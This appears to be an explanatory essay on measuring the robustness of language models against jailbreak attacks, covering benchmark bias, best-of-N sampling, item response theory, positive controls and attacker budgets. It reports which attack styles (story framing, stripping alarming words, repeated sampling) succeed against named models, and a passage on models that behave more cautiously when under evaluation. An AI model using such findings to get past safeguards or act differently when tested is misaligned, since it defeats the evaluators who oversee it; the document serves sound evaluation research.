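Published attacks are mostly ones that worked on somebody's model, which biases later comparisons. Suppose two models are equally robust and each fails on its own random 10% of attacks. Testers collect 100 attacks that succeeded against the first model and replay them on the second. The first model fails on all 100 and the second on about 10, so the second looks ten times safer. If the testers had collected the attacks from the second model, the first would have looked ten times safer.

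The same bias affects A's four failures. If B refuses those four prompts, the laboratory has learned that it fixed those failures, but not that B has fewer weaknesses than A. To compare the models fairly, it needs attacks collected from other models, or a new search for attacks against both A and B.

Some attacks carry over between models much better than others. Nguyen and colleagues tested one that places the same set of harmful example conversations before every request. According to their language-model judge, it succeeded on 44% of requests with Vicuna, 2% with Qwen3 and none with Llama 2. According to the same judge, the attack that hides a request in a fictional story succeeded on between 30% and 50% of requests with each of the three models. A test of Llama 2 that used only the first attack, chosen because it worked on Vicuna, would have recorded no successful attacks and missed the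 model's vulnerability to the second.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tested an attacking model that its developers had trained against Llama 3 8B. Given 1,000 attempts per request, it succeeded on at least 99% of requests against the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, but on 72% to 75% against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, depending on the judge. The gap doesn't just reflect greater robustness in GPT-4.1-mini, because an attack that makes small random changes to the text did about as well on it (89% to 93%) as on Llama (88% to 98%). Most likely, the trained attacker had learned weaknesses specific to the Llama family.

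### Defences fitted to the list

Once an attack set is public, developers can train their models to refuse every prompt in it. They can also fit a model to the set without training on it, by using the score to choose between versions. Suppose a laboratory makes 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3%, and tests them all on the same 100 prompts. Each version has a 4.8% chance of passing every prompt. If the versions fail independently, there is a 62% chance that at least one of them does so. The laboratory can then release that version and report no failures, although the version is no safer than the other 19.

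Kaur distinguishes *behavioural safety*, where a model refuses particular phrasings of a request, from *structural safety*, where it avoids the harm however the request is phrased. A benchmark result is evidence of structural safety only if the model also refuses reworded versions and new families of attack. She recommends that developers publish the ASR on attack families kept out of development alongside the ASR on familiar ones, and that independent bodies maintain private test sets.

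As with any comparison, a difference between the public and private failure rates may be due to chance when the samples are small. With 100 prompts in each set, even zero public failures and five private ones could be chance. A private set also gradually becomes less useful if the developer sees the score after each test and adjusts the model in response.

### Refusals that depend on alarming words

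A model could pass a benchmark by reacting to words such as "steal" or "illegal" instead of to what the user is asking for. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, tested this by using a language model to remove the alarming wording from harmful requests while keeping their harmful aim. They sent both versions to ten models. The table gives the average ASR.

| Suite | Requests used | Original wording | Alarming wording removed |
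|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.5% | 88.1% |

Two of the models are close counterparts to model B. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no failures on the 207 AdvBench requests in their original wording, which gives an upper bound of 1.4% on each model's failure rate. After the rewriting, they failed on 81% and 96% of the requests. The bound was valid, but only for requests worded like those in AdvBench. The rewriting also moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from the joint lowest ASR of the ten models to the highest.

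A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the answers, which could inflate the ASR if it tends to see harm in answers to its own prompts. Golchin and Wetter did compare its ratings with human ones. They also counted an answer to a rewritten request as a success only if it was both unsafe and usable in practice, whereas an answer to an original request only had to be unsafe. Even if half of the successes on the rewritten AdvBench requests were false positives, the ASR would be about eleven times the ASR on the original requests.

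The rewriting also changed the setting of some requests, which is itself a familiar type of attack, so the results don't show how much of the increase came from the words alone. They do show that changing how requests were presented weakened these models' refusals. Because the companies had also judged these models reasonably safe, Golchin and Wetter suspect that the companies' internal tests and training rely on the same cues. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect.

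They also found that more than 45% of AdvBench's requests are nearly identical to another request in the set, by a strict measure of similarity. With a looser threshold, only about 11% are unique, compared with 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. They kept one request from each group of near-duplicates, which reduced AdvBench from 520 requests to the 207 in the table. For a model with no failures, counting 207 trials instead of 520 raises the upper bound on its failure rate from 0.57% to 1.4%.

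### Prompts unlike real traffic

Golchin and Wetter argue that real attackers rarely write as openly as AdvBench does, but this is an assumption. Kaur's comparison of benchmark prompts with real user queries comes closest to measuring it. She calculated similarity from shared words and from a neural network's representation of meaning. On average, benchmark prompts had a similarity to one another of 0.18 by words and 0.19 by meaning, compared with 0.057 and 0.055 to the user queries.

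These figures show that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary use, but nobody designed them to. Prompts on any narrow theme, such as recipes, would resemble each other more than they resembled a mixture of everything people ask. The comparison also doesn't show how far the benchmarks are from real attacks, as Kaur stresses. She interprets AdvBench and HarmBench as two samples from one narrow region, but her other measurements fit this less well. On two measures of the distance between whole collections, the benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the user queries.

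Language is a more concrete difference, since the common suites are mostly in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* that models are less safe in other languages. They argue that the usual success rate mixes several causes, and propose a statistical model that separates a language model's general robustness from the difficulty of the prompt and of the language.

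If a laboratory knows the make-up of its traffic, it can correct for this kind of mismatch by testing each part separately and weighting the results by share of traffic. Suppose B never fails in English but fails on 10% of harmful requests in another language, and a fifth of harmful requests are in that language. The overall failure rate is 2%, but a test only in English would give 0%. The weighted rate works for users who don't choose their language to get past the safeguards, but an attacker can send every request in the other language, where B fails 10% of the time.

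### One attempt or many

Attackers can also try the same request repeatedly. If a request succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the probability of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. The ASR after *N* attempts is the average of this probability over the requests, so it depends on how *p* varies between them.

A model with an ASR of 1% at one attempt per request may fail 1% of the time on every request, in which case at least one of 90 attempts succeeds on 60% of requests. Or it may always fail on 1% of requests and never on the others, in which case the ASR is still 1% after 90 attempts. The last row of the table shows a case in between, where attacks almost never succeed on most requests but succeed fairly easily on a few.

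| How the failures are spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 90 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1% of the time | 1% | 10% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 1% of requests always fail | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Uneven spread with an average of 1% | 1% | 7% | 21% | 37% |

A benchmark with one answer per prompt can't distinguish between these cases, however many prompts it has. Model A's four failures in 100 are equally consistent with a 4% failure rate on every prompt and with a model that always fails on four prompts and never on the other 96. After 90 attempts per prompt, the ASR would be 97% in the first case and 4% in the second.

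A single attempt per request can miss failures on many requests. Llama 2 had passed one run through 50 unmodified requests, but when Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers per request, the language-model judge recorded at least one failure on half of the requests, and the classifier did so on 80%. If every request had the same chance of failure, a rate of only 0.7% per answer would be enough to reach 50%. A model with that rate would pass a single run through the 50 requests 71% of the time, so the first clean result was unsurprising.

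The true rates probably vary between requests, but the published results can't show by how much, because they count only the requests with at least one failure. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.7% of safe answers would also produce a 50% success rate after 100 attempts, even if the model never failed. Such false alarms probably don't explain the whole result, because the informal human reading found failures on about 42% of requests. Nguyen and colleagues leave open how much of the increase comes from harmful behaviour that the model usually suppresses, and how much from incoherent answers that fool the judge. They recommend publishing a plot of the success rate against the number of attempts.

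### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

Running 1,000 attempts on every request is expensive, so Feng and colleagues developed a method called SABER to predict the result from a smaller number. It works as follows:

1. The tester makes *n* attempts on each request and counts the successes.
2. SABER assumes that the success probabilities of the requests follow a *beta distribution*, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The number of successes per request then follows a *beta-binomial* distribution, and SABER finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely.
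3. It projects the share of requests that will still be unbroken after *N* attempts. This share shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−α).

The version that did best in most of their tests starts from the ASR already observed after *n* attempts:

predicted ASR after *N* attempts = 1 − (1 − ASR after *n* attempts) × (*n*/*N*)^α

A larger α means that repeated attempts break the remaining requests faster. (One sentence in the paper states the reverse, but the formula is clear.) Making ten times as many attempts breaks about 21% of the requests that had held out if α is 0.1, and about 60% if α is 0.4. The uneven row in the table above uses a beta distribution with α = 0.1 and β = 9.9.

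Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 HarmBench requests, using all 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 attempts, then compared the prediction with the measured rate. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method that takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. The simpler method assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But the true rate for such a request could be as high as 3%, and at that rate at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

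The ranking of attacks also changed as the number of attempts grew. On GPT-4.1-mini, the attacking model trained on Llama did better than random changes to the text on the first attempt, but the random changes were ahead by the 15th. After 1,000 attempts, they led by 93% to 75% under one of the judges. A benchmark that allows each attack only one attempt can therefore give a higher score to an attack that does worse over many attempts.

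This is good evidence that the method works for attacks of this kind, because the researchers ran the 1,000 attempts instead of relying on the curve's fit to the first 100. However, the prediction was too low in 9 of the 12 combinations, by up to 6 points, making the models look safer than they were. The real ASR was at least 72% in every combination, so the results show little about models that rarely fail. The comparison also can't reveal mistakes by the judge, since the same judge scored both the 100 attempts and the 1,000.

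The method doesn't help with the tests of A and B, because with one answer per prompt, the data determine only the average of the distribution, not its spread. Even if B had passed many attempts on every prompt, the best-fitting curve would predict no failures after any number of attempts, and the laboratory would still need an upper bound. For a model that sometimes fails, Feng and colleagues' simulations suggest that about 50 attempts on each of 159 requests are enough to estimate the spread well. They note that the fitted values apply only to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge. The formula also assumes independent attempts, so it doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each refusal.

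Predictions like these depend most on requests that succeed only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts, which are the ones testers have seen least. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how misleading estimates about rare events can be. The study estimated the *tail index*, which describes how quickly extreme scores become rarer, for the most toxic answers that four open models gave to ordinary prompts. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's input seemed to raise its tail index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009.

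The pilot had gone wrong because each estimate used only the most toxic 5% of answers, 100 in all. The fit had still passed a standard test. Zhou's checks also caught two other kinds of false positive. Toxicity scores piled up near their maximum of 1, which made the tails look much heavier than they were. Other estimates were unstable when the cut-off for an extreme answer moved slightly. Zhou had fixed the rules for a positive finding before the 30,000-prompt runs, and no comparison met them.

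The study doesn't refute SABER, since it covers toxicity scores rather than jailbreaks and Zhou describes SABER's approach as complementary. But a laboratory that extrapolates should still check that α stays about the same when it adds attempts or leaves out some requests, and should run the full number of attempts on at least a sample of the requests.

### What a fixed list is good for

Fixed lists have an advantage over adaptive attacks for tracking changes to a model, its instructions or its filters, because the laboratory can repeat the same test after each change. An adaptive attack writes different prompts for each model and can give a different result on each run. If B passed a prompt on the fixed list last week and fails it today, the laboratory can examine that answer. It should first run the list twice on the unchanged model to see how many results change by chance.

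A fixed list also lets the laboratory compare two models prompt by prompt, which reduces noise in the comparison when the models tend to fail on the same prompts. An adaptive test can at best pair results by the underlying request. A fixed list is also cheap enough to use as a first screen. A model that fails on well-known attacks needs more work before anybody pays an expert to attack it.

Finally, some attackers don't adapt. They copy a jailbreak from a forum, try it once or twice, and give up. For them the average is the right measure, if the list contains the attacks in circulation and weights them by how often people use them. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the AI companies can check the weights. The openly worded requests in AdvBench may also be closer to what these attackers write than to what a skilled attacker would write.

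### Getting more from fewer prompts

Running even a fixed list of prompts every day takes a lot of computing. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues estimate that running modern safety suites in full takes around 100,000 responses, most of which do little to distinguish one model from another. *Item response theory*, which examiners developed for tests such as the GRE, is a way to find the prompts that distinguish models well.

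Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and 192 models. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. In their model, the probability that a language model gives the response that the benchmark rewards is:

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the language model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty, and *a* is its *discrimination*, which measures how sharply the prompt separates models above that difficulty from models below it. A prompt provides *a*²*P*(1 − *P*) of information, so one that a model has a 50% chance of passing provides about 25 times as much as an equally discriminating one that it has a 99% chance of passing. This also explains why B's clean result is uninformative, since a model that passes every prompt may be far above the difficulty of them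 all or only a little above it.

An adaptive test in this sense chooses each prompt from the fixed list based on the model's earlier answers, rather than writing new attacks. With about ten prompts chosen this way, estimates of a model's full score on HarmBench and two other suites had 18% to 34% less error than with ten random prompts. Each estimate used 97% to 99% fewer prompts than running the full suite. The researchers checked this on models they hadn't used to choose the prompts. But the advantage shrinks quickly as the number of prompts grows. With 50 prompts, a random sample did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

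The study also examined whether the eight benchmarks measure the same thing. Three underlying factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models, compared with 47% for a single factor. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answers to harmless requests that sound harmful. The correlations between OR-Bench-Hard and the two main refusal benchmarks were between −0.67 and −0.77. A laboratory could therefore improve a model's HarmBench score by making it refuse more of everything, and an average over all eight benchmarks would hide the trade-off. The pattern is also consistent with many models refusing requests because they contain alarming words, though it doesn't prove that they do.

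The factors are less certain than the negative correlation. One statistical criterion favoured two factors instead of three, and the researchers say they haven't validated their names for the factors. AdvBench, which contains plainly harmful requests, fell under contextual harm together with a benchmark of health questions. Only those two benchmarks in the study were scored by phrase matching, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) raises a more general concern about the method, which is that data from AI benchmarks often depart from the conditions of human testing.

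One such departure is that the analysis of factors had 134 test-takers, whereas many human exams have thousands. With so few models, a prompt can appear to discriminate well between them by chance. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models in half, the 25 AdvBench prompts that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

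The same fixed prompts can help detect a model that behaves differently during a test. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible when under evaluation, either throughout the test, only on one type of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. They then looked for improbable patterns, such as passing hard prompts but failing easy ones. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, this check caught 90% of the models that were cautious on one type of harm and 97% of those that reacted to the trigger, but only 35% of those that were cautious throughout, because they looked like ordinary models with stricter refusals. Adding a second check, which compared each model's ability with its own earlier results, raised detection to at least 94% in all three cases, though the two checks together must flag at least as many ordinary models as the first alone. These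 models were following an instruction, and a model trained to evade the checks might be much harder to catch.

A short test still can't replace a long one when the laboratory wants to rule out rare failures. Ten prompts without a failure give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. A more precise estimate from so few prompts has to rely on how earlier models behaved, and may be wrong for a new model with an unusual weakness. The study also removed prompts on which every model gave the same result, because they can't help rank models. But in a regression test, a prompt that every earlier model has passed is worth keeping, since a failure on it would be a clear sign that something had changed.

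## What does it show when an adaptive attack fails?

Suppose the laboratory hires an expert to attack model B, and the expert gives up after 100 attempts, each based on B's answers to the earlier ones. B may be hard to break, but the expert may also have tried an approach that could not work, a bug may have weakened the attack program, or another expert might have succeeded. A failed attack is a null result, like B's 0 failures on the fixed prompts, so it needs its own positive control and sample size. The earlier controls checked only whether the harness would record a failure, so this one needs to check whether the attack can cause one.

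Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks defeated 12 defences, say that a test can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". How strongly a failed attack supports a defence depends on how likely the attack was to find a weakness if there was one.

### Attacking something that should break

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, warn that attacks on image classifiers very often fail because the tester made a correctable mistake in applying them. It is also easy to design an attack that can't work on any model. They recommend trying a new attack on a model with known weaknesses, or on one the tester has deliberately made insecure. If the attack fails there too, its failure against the defended model is no evidence that the defence works.

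The control is most useful if the two systems differ only in the defence. Developers often make other changes too, for instance to repair a side effect of the defence, and these can stop an attack by accident. Carlini and colleagues suggest removing only the protective parts and attacking again. If the system still seems robust, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack. The laboratory could run the expert's attack, with the same number of attempts, on B without its filters or on a version of B from before its safety training.

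*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) includes a matched comparison of attacks on GPT-5.2 with and without the filter Llama Guard. The researchers had a library of 30 published attacks and allowed at most five attempts on each JailbreakBench request, starting with the attacks that had the best record on other requests. They succeeded on 77% of requests without the filter and 19% with it. Because the attacks usually worked without the filter, the drop is good evidence that the filter stopped many of them.

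The order of the attacks also mattered. In random order, five attempts succeeded on only 19% of requests against GPT-5.2 with no filter. This weak attack on an undefended model gave the same figure as a better attack on a defended one, and the two cases can be distinguished only by using the control.

The filter also changed the ranking of attacks: the one that had ranked first fell out of the top ten, and another rose from seventh to first. When the researchers let a language model suggest the order of attacks and revised it after each request, the success rate with the filter rose to 34.6%, compared with 79.8% without it. The filter's apparent benefit shrank from 58 percentage points to 45, even though this attacker only chose among existing attacks.

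### An attack with no limits

Attacks on image classifiers normally have to keep their changes small. Carlini and colleagues argue that without this limit an attack must succeed every time, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. A success rate below 100% therefore means the tester is applying the attack incorrectly. Even with a limit, no defence can work if the allowed changes are large enough. An attacker who may change each pixel by half its full range can turn any image plain grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing.

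*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) proposed a defence for image classifiers. It reports that its unlimited attacks reached 100% success and that success rose with the size of the permitted change. Such results show that the attack works, but not that it is the best one available. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass every check on their list.

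A stricter control tests an attack on systems where researchers know whether a successful attack exists. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) tested image classifiers for which researchers can often calculate this for a given image. One classifier's accuracy was over 22 percentage points higher under an established attack than under the paper's new one. The established attack worked, but it made the classifier look far more robust than it was.

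Text has no obvious equivalent of a small change to a pixel, so the rule needs adapting for language models. In a prompt-injection test, the laboratory could have the user ask the agent directly for the action the attacker wants. If the agent can't do it, perhaps because it has no permission to send email, no injection could have succeeded, and the failed attack isn't evidence that the agent resists injection.

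Carlini and colleagues also expect an attack designed for a particular defence to do at least as well as any other attack. The one designed for the defence Progent did worse than at least one other, which is a reason to check the attack for faults before crediting the defence.

Another check is to double the attacker's budget. If the success rate rises, the attack was stopped too early. The success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 nearly doubled between ten attempts and 100, so ten attempts would have been far too few. A larger budget didn't raise the success rate against AttriGuard. But a level success rate can also mean that the search is stuck, so it is worth restarting it from a different point.

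### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Kaur counts the expert's 100 attempts on B as a single trial, because if the first idea was wrong, the next 99 attempts may all repeat the mistake. A second trial has to start from the beginning, with a different person or random seed and nothing carried over from the first. She thinks the most likely way for her method to be misused in an evaluator's favour is to count linked attempts as independent trials.

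Zero successes in 100 independent attack campaigns would give a 95% confidence upper bound of 3.0% on the chance that another campaign of the same kind would succeed. After one failed campaign, the bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It falls to 45% after five failures and 14% after 20, and it takes 59 to reach 5%. These bounds don't apply to longer campaigns or more skilled attackers.

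A laboratory with a fixed budget has to choose between more campaigns and longer ones. Stanford AIMS Lab compares two plans that each take 50 hours. In the first, 50 testers each spend an hour on a wide range of attacks. In the second, five experts each spend ten hours on one kind of attack. If every campaign fails, the upper bound on the success rate is 5.8% for short campaigns and 45% for long ones, but the 5.8% bound applies to a weaker attacker. Which plan is more informative depends on how often each kind of campaign would break an unsafe model.

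### Kaur's measure of discrimination

Kaur uses two probabilities to express how much a failed campaign shows. The first, *q*1, is the probability that the campaign gets harmful output from an unsafe system. The second, *q*0, is the probability that it does so from an acceptably safe one. The *discrimination* of the campaign is:

κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*1)/(1 − *q*0)]|

The two terms in the fraction are the chances that an unsafe system and a safe one survive the campaign. The result is in bits, and each bit halves the odds that the system is unsafe. If *q*1 is 90% and *q*0 is 10%, an unsafe system has a 10% chance of surviving and a safe one has a 90% chance. The safe system is nine times as likely to survive, so one failed campaign provides log₂ 9, or about 3.17, bits of evidence. Someone who began with even odds should now put the chance that the system is unsafe at 10%.

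| Test with no successful attack | *q*1 | *q*0 | Evidence in bits | Odds of "unsafe" divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 | 1.3 |
| 1 campaign | 90% | 10% | 3.17 | 9 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 10% | 15.85 | 59,049 |
| 5 campaigns | 90% | 85% | 2.92 | 7.6 |

At the rates in the first row, about 4,400 failed prompts from a fixed list would give as much evidence as one failed campaign in the second row. The attacker in the last row breaks unsafe systems as often as the one in the second row, but it breaks safe systems almost as often, so five of its failures give less evidence than one failure in the second row. If the two rates were equal, a failed campaign would give no evidence. An attack success rate alone isn't enough to judge how much evidence a failure gives, because it covers only one of the two rates.

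Kaur chose the rates to illustrate the formula and didn't estimate them for any real attack. She also overstates the difference in evidence between the two kinds of campaign, which she puts at two orders of magnitude. The figures are 3.17 and 0.58 bits per campaign, a factor of about five.

How strongly a failed attack indicates that a system is safe depends on the ratio between a safe system's chance of surviving the attack and an unsafe system's chance. The gap between *q*1 and *q*0 can be a poor guide to this ratio. One failure by an attacker who breaks 99% of unsafe systems and 90% of safe ones provides 3.32 bits of evidence, slightly more than one failure by an attacker with rates of 90% and 10%. But the laboratory would have to know that *q*1 is at least 99%. To show this with 95% confidence, it would need to run 299 campaigns against unsafe systems, all successful.

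The GPT-5.2 results show that a more successful attack isn't always more informative. Suppose we treat the unfiltered version as the unsafe system and the filtered version as the safe one, although a model that fails on 19% of requests isn't really safe. Five failed attempts on a request would then carry 1.8 bits with the fixed order of attacks and 1.7 bits with the adaptive order, even though the adaptive order succeeded more often against both versions.

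To estimate *q*1, the laboratory needs a positive control. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report how often their attacks succeed on them. Estimating *q*0 is harder because it requires a system already known to be acceptably safe. Kaur suggests using an upper bound on *q*0, which gives a cautious figure for the discrimination. Suppose the same kind of campaign breaks ten out of ten unsafe controls and none of ten safe ones. The lower bound on *q*1 is 74% and the upper bound on *q*0 is 26%, so one failed campaign against B carries at least 1.5 bits. Even a perfect record on 20 controls therefore guarantees only that a failed campaign lowers the odds that B is unsafe by a factor of about three.

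The controls may also be easier to break than B would be if it were unsafe. An attack that works on a model with no filter might be unlikely to find a single gap in a good filter. The laboratory could test this by planting such a gap, for example by switching off the filter in one language, and seeing whether the expert finds it without being told. Kaur adds that *q*1 would also be too high if the target, unlike the control, recognised the test and behaved better.

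### When two success rates are comparable

A positive control produces a second success rate, and the laboratory must know that the two rates are comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for this. *Conceptual coherence* requires both rates to estimate comparable quantities, so the goals, the definition of success and the rule for combining attempts must match. *Measurement validity* requires each rate to measure its quantity accurately. Stanford AIMS Lab takes this to mean that the judge must miss failures and raise false alarms at the same rates in both tests.

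Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from a 2023 paper that compared two attacks on Llama 2 13B. The new attack had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for an established one. But the new attack collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the most promising to the judge, while the established attack had only one answer per request. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being harmful, independently of the others, repetition alone would produce a harmful answer to 98% of requests. A fairer comparison would have let the established attack use 392 of the 500 prompts it produced during its search.

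Some jailbreaks may add little to simple repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues reached a success rate of 83% on the smaller Llama 2 7B by sending each unchanged request 50 times. That is close to the 88% that the best of 17 jailbreaks had scored on the same model in an earlier study, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges. Still, a laboratory that uses such a jailbreak on a weakened model as a control should also send that model the unchanged requests the same number of times. Otherwise the control might succeed through repetition alone, and the laboratory wouldn't know whether the jailbreak itself works.

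A change of budget can reverse a comparison between attacks. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, rewriting the request went from a 32-point lead over hiding it in a story to a 50-point deficit. In the first comparison, the story attack had one answer per request, while rewriting had five separate searches of up to five rounds each. In the second, the story attack had five answers and rewriting had a single search of up to five rounds. Rewriting therefore lost four of its five starting points as well as most of its answers.

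The choice of the 50 requests is unlikely to explain either gap. Even if the two attacks never succeeded on the same request, which would make the comparison as noisy as possible, an exact test would give *p*-values of about 0.03 and 0.0001. But Nguyen and colleagues ran each version only once and don't claim that another run would give the same difference.

Even the second comparison wasn't fully matched. Both attacks could submit up to five answers, but the rewriting attack also called the model to reword prompts and check for refusals. Matching budgets therefore requires choosing a unit, such as queries to the target, tokens, money or working hours. Results at several budgets are more informative than a result at one, because a single budget can favour either attack.

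A judge can distort a comparison even when it is equally accurate on both systems. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each fail on half the requests, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge makes more false alarms on one system and misses more failures on the other, so the measured failure rates are 60% and 46%. A confidence interval wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only sampling error.

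### Attacks that fool the judge

An automated attack can learn to fool the judge that guides it, as Nasr's team found with reinforcement learning. Some attacks also fool judges by accident. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes produce made-up, useless content that common judges mistake for a successful attack, and suggest that attacks using strings of nonsense characters may cause this more often. They also describe a safe style of response, specific to Claude 2.1, that two judges often marked as harmful.

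A judge that mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones normally makes an attack look too successful, but it can also produce a false null result. Many attacks stop as soon as the judge reports a success. If a person later finds that the answer was harmless, the laboratory may record a failed attack even though most of the attacker's budget was unused. The laboratory should instead reject the false success and let the search continue. A separate judge for the final score doesn't solve this problem because, as Nguyen and colleagues note, early stopping affects which answers reach that judge.

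### How large a budget should the attacker have?

Researchers disagree about how much money, time and computing power a tester should give the attacker. Nasr and colleagues assume ample resources, following the tradition in cryptography of assuming that the attacker knows how the system works and has great computing power. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it would take more resources than current technology can provide, but not if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours. Carlini and colleagues similarly argue that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps of a search but not 1,000.

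Others argue that making attacks harder is itself protection. Many attackers have little time or skill, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice them. Nasr and colleagues partly concede this, saying that filters can have practical value against unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Carlini and colleagues say that the test should depend on its purpose, and that a defence against real attackers should have a realistic attacker in its threat model. They add that an attack must stay within the limits the defence states. If B's developer claims only that B resists ten attempts, a success on attempt 500 doesn't refute the claim, though customers would want to know about it.

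The GPT-5.2 experiment provides some evidence on how many tokens an attacker needs for one success, calculated as the average number used per request divided by the success rate. In the fixed order, a success took about 4,600 tokens without the filter and 70,000 with it, about 15 times as many. With the adaptive order, a success with the filter took about 31,000 tokens, or 65,000 including the tokens used to plan the order, most of which came from a cache. A test with a poor attacker can therefore overstate how much effort it takes to break a defence. Claims that a defence makes attacks take more effort need to be tested with an adaptive attacker, just as claims that it can't be broken do.

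Whether a 15-fold increase matters depends on the attacker. A criminal group can easily produce 70,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, but that might be too much for somebody whose account is suspended after a few suspicious requests. The increase also matters less if one person publishes a method that works on many requests, because everyone else can then use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it. The laboratory should therefore measure the effort needed to repeat a successful attack as well as the effort needed to find it.

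The tests favoured by the two sides support different claims:

| Test | Result | What the developer or tester can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ample budget | The attack succeeds | An attacker with these resources can break the defence |
| Ample budget, with a successful positive control | The attack fails | The defence resisted this kind of attack up to this budget |
| Limited budget, with and without the defence | The attack succeeds less often with the defence | The defence hinders attackers with this method and budget |

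The first result doesn't show how many ordinary attackers the defence would stop, and the third doesn't show that it would stop a determined one. Suppose five experts independently attack B for ten hours each and all fail, although each has broken a weakened version of B in the same time. The laboratory can say with 95% confidence that a ten-hour attack of this kind would succeed less than 45% of the time, but it can't apply that limit to an attack that lasts a month.
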